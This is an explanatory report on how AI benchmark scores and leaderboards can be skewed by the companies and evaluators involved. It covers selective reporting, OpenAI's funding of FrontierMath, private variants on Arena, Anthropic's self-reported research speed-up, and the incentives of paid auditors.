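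A company can go further and choose the best version of its model separately for each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. With ten equally good versions to choose from, every published score would rise by 1.54 standard deviations, and probably no single version would have earned them all. If the company presents those scores as one model's, it is making a false statement as well as selecting results.

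### Benchmarks and rivals left out

Choosing among benchmarks has a similar effect. Suppose two companies' models are equally good overall, but the gap between their scores varies across twelve benchmarks with a standard deviation of 4 points. If one company publishes only the seven benchmarks that favour it most, its model will lead by an average of 0.63 standard deviations, or 2.5 points. Its rival can claim the same lead by publishing its own best seven, and only two benchmarks will appear in both announcements.

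AI developers often highlight different benchmarks when they announce models. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in the announcement of only one model. Even the most common, a mathematics contest called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

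Some of this has nothing to do with companies choosing benchmarks that favour them. The sample includes models that produce text, images, sound and video, and these need different tests. The study also covers public announcements and excludes model cards, the more technical documents in which companies often report further results. The 63.2% is therefore good evidence that buyers have trouble comparing models, but it doesn't measure how many bad results companies withheld.

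A missing score is hard to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no results on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests on which Indian models do best. The strongest models already score above 90 on MMLU, so it hardly separates them any more, which is a good reason to drop it. But a developer might also omit a test because it costs too much to run or because the result would look bad. *GardenBench* (2026) criticises specialised benchmarks for making such omissions easy. In the example with twelve benchmarks, readers could correct for the selection only if they knew that the company had run twelve.

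Developers can also change what a score appears to mean. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. Several developers presented it as a test of reasoning. xAI listed it under "Coding" for one model and "Cost-efficient Intelligence" for another.

### A fully disclosed test that favours the seller

Publishing every result would not fully solve the problem, because a company can choose a test whose honest result is likely to suit it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, works out how much such a choice can help whoever makes it. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to carry out and has to tell the judge whatever it finds. The same arithmetic applies when a company chooses a test and has to tell a buyer the result.

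Suppose 30% of models are good enough for the buyer's work. The buyer knows this and will buy a model only if it has at least a 50% chance of being good enough. The company picks a test before it knows whether its model is good enough. The buyer knows exactly how the test works and always sees the true result. For every 100 models, the buyer's purchases depend on the test as follows.

| Test | Good models bought | Bad models bought | Total bought |
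|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes only good models | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Passes every good model and three in seven bad ones | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Passes every model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third test passes 60 models, and half of them are good. A buyer who sees a pass correctly concludes that the model has a 50% chance of being good, and buys it. The buyer learns nothing from a pass on the fourth test, so they still think the chance is 30% and don't buy.

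Across all possible test results, the buyer's estimates of the chance that a model is good must average 30%, because that is the true share of good models. The buyer buys only when the estimate is at least 50%, so no test could lead to a purchase more than $0.3/0.5 = 60\%$ of the time.

Only the seller benefits from the test here, even though the buyer believes nothing false. Someone who buys at 50% gains as much from a good purchase as they lose from a bad one, so the 30 good purchases and 30 bad ones cancel out and leave the buyer no better off than if they had bought nothing.

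Buyers who require a higher chance that the model is good get a better test. If this buyer required a 75% chance, the company could sell at most $0.3/0.75 = 40\%$ of the time, and the test that maximizes its sales would pass only one bad model in seven.

The calculation rests on two generous assumptions, that companies publish their failures and that buyers know what share of bad models pass. AI benchmarks rarely come with that figure. A buyer who thinks one bad model in seven passes, when the true figure is three in seven, will put the chance that a passing model is good at 75% and buy with far too much confidence.

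A company can also tailor its model to a known test, even without leaked questions, by concentrating training on the kinds of task the test covers. The score rises because the model has improved, but the improvement may be narrower than readers assume. Truong and colleagues prove that if an evaluator doesn't know every task that matters to society, no fixed, published test can guarantee that developers will build the model that is best overall.

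### Tests that AI companies write

Baack and colleagues collected 231 benchmarks, 36 of which came wholly or partly from a developer that used them to score its own model. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own benchmarks. More than half of the 36 dated from 2025, compared with 28% of all 231.

Developers can have good reasons to write tests. *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a test of how chatbots handle mental health, points out that existing tests may be too easy for a new model or may not cover an ability it has gained. The paper gives more reason for suspicion when a company releases a model and a test together and ranks its own model first, since the company probably had the test available during training.

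The choice of test questions can also favour some models without anybody intending it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. Suppose two models each solve half of all possible questions, and their failures are unrelated. If the organisers keep only the questions that the first model failed, the first scores about zero and the second scores 50%. A company that filters questions this way using its previous model will make its new one look like a huge advance. A rival's model not used in the filtering gets the same advantage, so the distortion is worst in comparisons between old and new models.

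Cognition sells an AI programming agent called Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such agents. In October 2026 it launched FrontierCode 2.0, which, according to Cognition's announcement, grades AI-written changes to a program on whether the program's maintainers would accept them. This standard is more useful than automatic checks alone, but it leaves more to judgement because somebody has to decide what a maintainer would accept.

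In November 2026, Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2 reported a FrontierCode score of 49.1%, the best in the company's comparison. Anthropic didn't write the test, but it did choose to feature it and select which rivals to show beside its model.

Companies also influence when people stop relying on a benchmark. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but in February 2026 it said the benchmark was no longer useful. Epoch AI's September 2026 review of the benchmark gives OpenAI's two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so no single correction can fix the old results.

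The withdrawal cast doubt on scores that OpenAI had advertised, which makes its reasons more believable. Outsiders can also largely check those reasons, because the problems are public. But a company may also be glad to retire a test where it can no longer pull ahead of its rivals, and OpenAI could have made the same announcement for that reason as for the sound ones.

### Company scores and outside scores

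If companies inflate their scores, the scores they report should usually be higher than those outsiders get for the same models. *GardenBench* mentions that outside researchers have reported lower scores on some benchmarks, but a few cases don't establish a pattern.

The largest collection of scores doesn't show whether developers inflate their own results either. Reuel and colleagues found only 180 model-benchmark pairs in it with results from both the developer and an outsider. Scores differed by more than 5% in 52% of the groups where several organisations had reported on the same measure, but in only 7.2% of all the pairs with more than one reporting party. Both figures count disagreements regardless of which party's score was higher.

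Epoch AI found that the GPQA Diamond scores developers report match those from independent runs, which is evidence that companies don't routinely make up their results. But GPQA Diamond is a short test that many people can repeat, so a company that inflated its score would run a high risk of being caught.

Outsiders check results on agent benchmarks less often. In the collection by Reuel and colleagues, the developer was the only one to report results in 15.1% of cases for agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The choice of scaffold can also move an agent's score by 11 or 15 points, so companies have the most room to tilt scores in their favor on the benchmarks that outsiders check least.

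When an outside tester reports a lower score than the company did, the outside score may be the wrong one. Many testers reach models through other firms' computers, and some of those firms cut answers short or return errors. When Epoch ran GPQA Diamond on the Chinese model GLM-4.6 through 15 providers, scores ranged from around 80% to below 40%, according to a chart described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Epoch deliberately counted failed connections as wrong answers in this experiment, which it wouldn't do in its normal testing. It also found that providers handled new models noticeably worse than established ones, so outside scores are least reliable just after a launch, when people most want them.

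Honest mistakes can also raise a score. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because someone had apparently set up the test environment wrongly. The environment contained each program's full history, including later corrections, and the model read the solutions there. The Decoder reports that the model attracted a lot of attention before a developer spotted the mistake.

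Luck could therefore explain an entire five-point gap on GPQA Diamond, and the scaffold could explain an entire ten-point gap on an agent benchmark. Neither gap would be much evidence of dishonesty. A pattern across many models and tests would be better evidence, but the published scores are too few and too poorly documented to reveal one.

Even when everyone acts in good faith, a company can bias its results by looking harder for mistakes that lower its scores than for mistakes that raise them. Suppose mistakes in setting up a test are equally likely to add 4 points or subtract 4. If engineers find and fix the mistake when a score is disappointing but publish the score when it is pleasing, half of the faulty tests end up correct and half end up 4 points too high. The average error across the faulty tests is then 2 points in the company's favour.

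Buyers may also learn little about their own work from a score that is correct and easy to reproduce. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* compared the gains that Anthropic reported on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of programming agents, with changes in how often projects accepted developers' work. It looked at developers who switched to the newer models, in the seven days before and after each release. Their acceptance rate did not rise with the scores. The study's explanation is that developers mostly give agents clear, simple tasks that the older model could already do. A week is a short time, though, and if developers gave the new model harder tasks, the acceptance rate might have stayed flat even though the model was more useful.

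### Anthropic's report on its own research speed

Companies also assess how dangerous their models are, and in these assessments a low score may make the company look better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several kinds of danger. For example, it examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, since AI that rapidly improves AI could leave people little time to deal with problems.

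Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI's acceleration of AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote the threshold, measured its own progress against it and reported the result. The August report also lists an updated version of the threshold among recent changes to the policy.

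In the public version of that report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

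The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. If an estimate of 1.97 had an uncertainty range from 1.3 to 3, there would be almost a 50% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not enough to make clear whether the figure was above 2. The statement also described only the present, while the threshold also covers what the company expects.

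In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered the company's progress more broadly. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The estimate is for October, so it doesn't prove that the August figure was wrong for July.

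Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both documents, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the October study. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers speed up. That is a serious reason, but a company could also give it for removing evidence that embarrassed it. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

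Anthropic's stake did not clearly favour either answer. Crossing the threshold would invite scrutiny, but rapid progress appeals to investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its first filing for the sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

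Outside review can also change what a company publishes. METR (2026) had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's previous risk report in May. It issued a review and then an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the update described.

### The case for companies testing their own models

METR's calculation of 1.97 depended on figures that Anthropic had collected about itself. Outsiders can't measure a company's research speed from its products alone, or test a model they don't know exists. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report covered Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release. If companies didn't test such models themselves, nobody would unless the companies gave outsiders access.

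Companies can also test their models sooner than outsiders can, and often more competently. They have the model before launch, when a bad result can still delay its release or lead to a fix. They know which interface and settings it needs, and they don't depend on an outside provider that may cut its answers short. An outsider who used the wrong interface for MiniMax's model could have underrated it by 23 points on tau-bench.

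Some companies publish results that count against them. Anthropic disclosed in August that the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

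Such admissions deserve more trust than boasts, because the company had a reason to leave them out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought better of the company after reading them, assuming it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers have to make that assumption about any first-party report. A company that admits to several faults may also gain unearned trust for the rest of the document.

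Baack and colleagues found no benchmark for bias, harm or safety in any of the 2025 launch announcements they studied. Companies usually put these results in model cards and similar technical documents, which fewer people see. One such document, Anthropic's August report, is 186 pages long.

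## Leaderboards and benchmarks funded by the companies they rank

A buyer who distrusts companies' own scores can look for outside ones, but AI companies often pay for those too, because they want to know how a model performs before they release it. Several well-known scorers therefore publish a free public ranking and sell services to the companies in it. A company may buy private tests of an unreleased model, samples of users' questions and votes, or a result in time for launch. Sometimes it also pays for the benchmark itself.

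The crudest way for a leaderboard to favor a paying company would be to add points to its model's score, but a single employee could expose that and ruin the business. Money can also affect a ranking without anyone falsifying a score. For example, a leaderboard might sell its users' past questions to a company, which could train its model on them. The model would get better at answering similar questions, and users would honestly prefer it. A company might also pay for twenty private tests and publish only the best result.

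A ranking can be biased even if the scorer doesn't favour anyone. An operator that sold past questions to any company at the same price would still produce a ranking biased towards the companies that could afford them. The operator's own stake matters more when it writes the rules. Whoever decides how many private tests to allow, how often each model appears and which results stay secret usually knows which customers would dislike each decision.

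### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A model gets a point only for a correct final answer. The best models at the time solved about 2% of the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

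OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, but the public learned this only later. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published afterward, sets out the terms. Epoch had approached several possible funders. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which it owns, and supplied money and technical expertise. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or solutions to anyone else.

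| | OpenAI | Other AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Text of 250 problems | Yes | Only with OpenAI's permission |
| Solutions to those 250 | Yes | Only with OpenAI's permission |
| Text of 50 held-out problems | Yes | Only with OpenAI's permission |
| Solutions to those 50 | No | No |

Epoch was still finalising the 50 held-out problems when it published these terms, so no one could have used those problems to check the score OpenAI announced in December.

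Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding late and incompletely. The contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could name it publicly. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know. Epoch accepts that it should have told them more systematically. When it named OpenAI as the funder in December, it still did not disclose who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

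OpenAI had the solutions, but Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in January 2025 that the company had verbally agreed not to use the material for training, and nobody has published evidence that it trained on them. Even without training on a test, a company can use it to choose among versions of a model or to decide which branches of mathematics the model should practise, an advantage OpenAI's rivals did not have.

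When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported in December. Epoch offered several innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power, and it might have tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure close to Epoch's. The 15-point gap is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's access to the problems raised its score.

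A better test would compare a model's score on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its score on the other 50, under identical settings. Even that can catch only a large advantage. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{250} + \tfrac{1}{50}\right)} \approx 0.067,$$

or 6.7 percentage points, so the two scores would have to differ by about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A model that had memorised the solutions would fail this test badly. One that had gained five points from well-chosen practice would probably pass. (OpenAI could also pay mathematicians to solve the 50 held-out problems, since it has the text, though that would be an expensive way to cheat.)

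Since then, Epoch's stated policy has been to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish such agreements without being asked. Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath scores, now mentions OpenAI's funding in its description of the benchmark. These disclosures address the secrecy but do not change OpenAI's privileged access to the original problems. OpenAI has also commissioned harder problems.

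Epoch had its own stake, because OpenAI was a source of future work. The April result counts in Epoch's favour, because it published a score far below OpenAI's headline figure after accepting a second commission from the company. One unwelcome result doesn't prove that Epoch would publish every such result, but there is no evidence that it ever changed or withheld a score to benefit OpenAI.

### From votes to ratings

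Arena has a much larger audience and much more money at stake. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The names then appear. Only votes cast before that count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

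Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, which gives each competitor $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If model A beats B in two-thirds of their comparisons, and B beats C in two-thirds of theirs, the strengths are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The method therefore predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, even if the two have never been compared.

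Arena reports each model's strength on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of $d$ points means an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead 51.4%. Small leads matter commercially because many models are within a few points of each other. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. Traders on prediction markets also bet on which company will rank first.

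### Private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had a stake too. They disclose this in the paper and explain that they began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than it should.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" combined several sources covering 2 million Chatbot Arena battles and 243 models from 42 organisations, between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing in secret, it also used 5,800 battles collected from the site in early 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. It found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. Google had 10 on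 the main site, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

A company could see how every variant was rated and publish the rating of only one. Companies can do the same best-of-N selection on their own benchmarks, but here strangers cast the votes and an outside body publishes the winner.

Singh and colleagues entered two copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,052 points and the other 1,069, and four entries from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

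Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. With margins of about 20 points either way, chance can easily produce a 17-point gap. But the critics had complained that a company allowed to pick the higher-scoring copy would gain four places without having a better model. The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to explain by chance alone.

The two sides differ most over how much a company gains from testing many variants. The critics' paper gives conflicting simulated gains, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the critics assumed the variants would differ. Arena ran its own simulation, set up using real votes, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests of identical models with 3,000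 votes each.

A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for luck alone. A rating based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{3000}} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}.$$

The highest score among 50 identical models would average about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above their true score. The effect of luck also shrinks as new votes arrive. If the early votes stay in the total, an 11-point bonus falls to about 5.5 points after another 3,000 votes and to about 1 point after another 27,000. But the press reports the ranking on launch day, before those votes arrive, so rivals are still at a disadvantage.

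But variants of a model are rarely identical. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of 27 will be about 30 points above the average, and collecting new votes will not remove that lead. Arena considers this a benefit because it sees helping companies find their best model as part of a benchmark's purpose.

That defence is reasonable if the winning variant is better in general, but weaker if the variant merely suits Arena's voters, who tend to be technically minded and to ask short questions. Each of the two larger Cohere models did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks, yet their Arena scores differed by 38 points. If one company picks from 27 candidates while another enters its only one, the ranking partly measures how many candidates each company tested.

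Arena denies that it gave anyone special treatment. It points to a policy on unreleased models published in March 2024, and says that any organisation could submit as many variants as capacity allowed and that it tested nine pre-release models for Cohere in 2025. The critics' evidence shows very unequal use of private testing, but not that Arena refused anybody. However, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the existing one had not made this clear.

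### Who got the data

In each battle, a company gets a vote on its model, and if it runs the model on its own computers, it can also keep the question Arena sends. Organisations whose models run on somebody else's computers often had to rely on public data or ask Arena for a fifth of the data involving their models.

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with publicly available weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Part of the reason is that Arena showed some models much more often. On their busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka. Running private variants also increases a company's share of the data. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one,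 its share of questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena disputed an early version of these figures, saying that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. The gap is mostly due to definitions, since the 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding the other models with public weights brings the critics' estimate to 38.6%. Arena also says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that many of those models happen to come from the biggest companies.

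To test whether Arena data helps, the critics trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training material that came from Arena. They then had another AI model judge each copy's answers against a Meta model's on ArenaHard, 500 difficult questions from Arena's users. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to see whether any improvement carried over.

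| Share of training material from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. Arena objects that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the result is not direct evidence about its leaderboard. The objection is fair with regard to the size of the gain. ArenaHard's rankings normally agree closely with Arena's, but training aimed at one kind of question could break that agreement. Still, the live site is more predictable than it seems. In January 2025, 7.3% of the questions Cohere had received from Arena the previous month came up again word for word.

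The critics also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort Bradley–Terry ratings when the questions change. For example, a model that is good at Russian gains nothing from a later rise in Russian questions if Arena has already retired it. Retirement was a little more common among open models (88% to 89%) than closed ones (80%), so it accounts for much less of the inequality than the private variants or the frequency of battles.

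### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised that one of the models, Maverick, had placed second on Arena. But Arena's visitors had voted on an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the one Meta released to the public. Meta had mentioned this in small print. When Arena later tested the released version, it placed 32nd.

Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was a special version, and that Meta had not interpreted the rules as Arena expected. Meta denied training its models on test questions. Yann LeCun later said that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks, which fits what happened on Arena.

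The experimental version was popular with Arena's visitors, and Arena calculated its rating correctly from genuine votes. The rating misled people because it was attached to a different product that had not received it, and Meta benefited from the error until outsiders noticed.

### Arena's rules since then

Arena has closed the particular gap that Meta used. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, a company that gets a rating through a public preview must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. The company must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs.

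Arena now labels ratings based on votes from before a model's release "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. In its first reply to the critics, it had planned to require 2,000 new votes, and only for models from companies that had tested more than ten at once. The current rule applies no matter how many models a company tested, but it doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

Once Arena begins testing a publicly available model, its maker cannot stop the test, and Arena will publish the result. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. It adjusts the calculation so that showing some models more often should not bias the ratings, but the makers of those models still receive extra data.

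Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result permanently and to set a strict limit on variants, such as three at a time. Arena adopted neither of these stronger changes. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently newer version of the policy, still lets companies test several variants before release and withdraw any of them. A company can therefore still choose its best candidate in private, and the main difference is that it now has to release the one it chose.

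### Paying customers

All the data in *The Leaderboard Illusion* comes from before Arena had a paid product, so the study can't show that anyone bought a better ranking. When Arena became a company in 2025, it wrote that it hadn't "fully worked out the business model". The study does suggest that a leaderboard can end up favouring large companies without selling them anything. Arena needed these companies' newest models to attract visitors, and even Arena's critics thought that concessions to them might have built up gradually.

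In September 2025 LMArena launched AI Evaluations, a service for AI companies and other businesses that includes detailed results, samples of the underlying votes and guaranteed delivery times. Customers pay according to how much they use, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). By June 2026 annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) had passed \$100 million, as chief executive Angelopoulos announced in the post *\$100M in eight months*. In October, investors put in another \$200 million at a valuation of \$3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a \$200 Million Series B*, 2026).

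Arena now earns its revenue from companies whose models it ranks. Sacra, a market-research firm, thinks the early revenue came mostly from a small number of large customers. If ten companies supplied all of it equally, each would pay \$10 million a year, and Arena would have good reason to worry about offending any of them. The payments would depend on Arena's results if customers left after a bad one, but there is no public evidence that any has.

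Charging by use also gives Arena a reason to want more testing. A limit of three variants would have cost it little in April 2025 but could now reduce its sales. Arena defended unlimited variants before it had anything to sell, so it would be wrong to conclude that it kept allowing them for the money. But that policy is harder to change now that income may depend on it.

When it launched the service, LMArena promised to treat all models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", and to offer flexible prices to nonprofits and the makers of open models. With all the votes, outsiders could recalculate the ratings and check whether LMArena had added points for a customer, but they couldn't tell how many private variants a company had tried. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025 so that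 anyone could reproduce it. The 2026 policies promise only "a fraction" of the data, which allows a rough check.

Critics have shown that private testing on Arena and access to its data are unequal, and either can change a ranking by itself. No published evidence shows that Arena has altered a vote, rating or ranking for money.

Design Arena, a leaderboard that opened in July 2025, has the same business model as Arena. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue had reached about \$60 million a year later. Most of the money came from leading AI companies, which pay for private evaluations, data on users' preferences and benchmark results on launch day.

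### Owners of secret tests

Keeping test questions secret seems to avoid some of these problems. Scale AI, for example, has run leaderboards based on questions it keeps private. In September 2025 it added a ranking based on votes from contributors in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

Scale's main business is selling human-made training data to AI companies, so, like Arena, it ranks its own customers. One of them, Meta, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. Angelopoulos told reporters that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Scale and similar firms.

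A firm that sells training material and also runs a benchmark could raise its customers' scores without showing them the test questions. If the same specialists write both the training material and the test, or follow the same guidelines on what makes a good answer, customers' models will learn the preferences the firm uses to score them. A rival that buys its material elsewhere may score lower on the test even if its model is no worse in ordinary use. The firm can also benefit from low scores, because exposing a weakness in every model helps it promote training material that might fix the problem.

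The argument for secrecy is that companies can't train on questions they have never seen. This is an advantage over public tests such as SWE-bench Verified, whose problems can end up in training data by accident.

But test questions are hard to keep secret. To test a commercial model, a benchmark's owner normally has to send the questions to the computers of the company that made it. The company then has the questions, though not the answers, unless it deletes them. The owner can respond by replacing questions regularly or by publishing only each company's first score on a given set.

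Keeping questions secret doesn't stop a benchmark's owner from favouring a customer, and it makes favouritism harder to detect. Readers can't see whether the questions suit one company's model or whether the marking was fair. This problem was especially serious with FrontierMath, because OpenAI had access to its problems while the public and OpenAI's rivals did not.

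## Audits chosen and paid for by the audited company

A hired auditor has more to lose by offending an AI company than a leaderboard operator, who can still sell to other companies. The company whose claims the auditor checks chose it, pays it and can replace it. But the auditor may see confidential records that no leaderboard operator sees. Accounting and credit rating have worked this way for decades, and several new laws and bills would set up a similar arrangement for checking AI companies' safety claims.

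### How a flat fee comes to depend on the result

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of \$1 million a year from an AI company, whatever it reports. The company renews the contract 90% of the time after a favourable report and 50% of the time after a critical one. If all the auditor's later reports are favourable, a renewed contract leads to ten years' work on average, worth \$10 million. A critical report this year therefore costs the auditor an expected

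$$(0.9 - 0.5) \times 10 = 4 \text{ million dollars}.$$

The flat fee works like a \$4 million bonus for a favourable report, four times the yearly profit, though the contract includes no bonus. Even without a threat from the company, the auditor has this incentive if it knows that clients sometimes leave after bad news.

A company can also get a lenient opinion even when every auditor judges honestly. Suppose its safety claim is borderline, and each of three firms has an independent 40% chance of accepting it. If the company can learn all three firms' views before hiring one, it has a $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%, chance of finding a firm that accepts.

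Companies learn which audit firms are strict, even without asking auditors for their views beforehand. Suppose strict firms lose 20% of their clients to lenient firms each year, and lenient firms lose 5% of theirs to strict ones. The shares stop changing when lenient firms have four-fifths of the clients, even though no firm has changed its standards.

The company can also shape the report without influencing the auditor's judgement, by controlling the auditor's access, time and scope. The software-writing model, for example, solves 77% of its problems under neutral settings and 82% under the company's own. An auditor hired only to check whether the model scored 82% under the company's stated settings can truthfully confirm that it did.

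Control over publication matters as much. If the contract lets the company keep a critical report private, the company may still use the report to fix the fault, but readers will see only the reports that companies choose to release.

### When reputation helps

An auditor also risks losing other business by being lenient. Suppose exposure of a lenient report would cost it half of that business. If it has 20 clients like the one above, the other 19 are worth \$190 million, so exposure would cost \$95 million. The auditor would earn more on average by being honest if the chance of exposure is above about 4%. An auditor with only three such clients would lose \$10 million, so the chance would have to be above 40%.

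So reputation should work best as a check on large auditors whose mistakes become public. Readers want a strict auditor, but the audited company does the hiring, and it will pay for a strict auditor's reputation only if customers, investors or regulators treat it better for doing so. When the law requires an audit and accepts one from any licensed firm, a company may gain little by hiring the strictest.

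### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings allow an unusually good test of these pressures. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and a better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. The agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For about four years, the two similar agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

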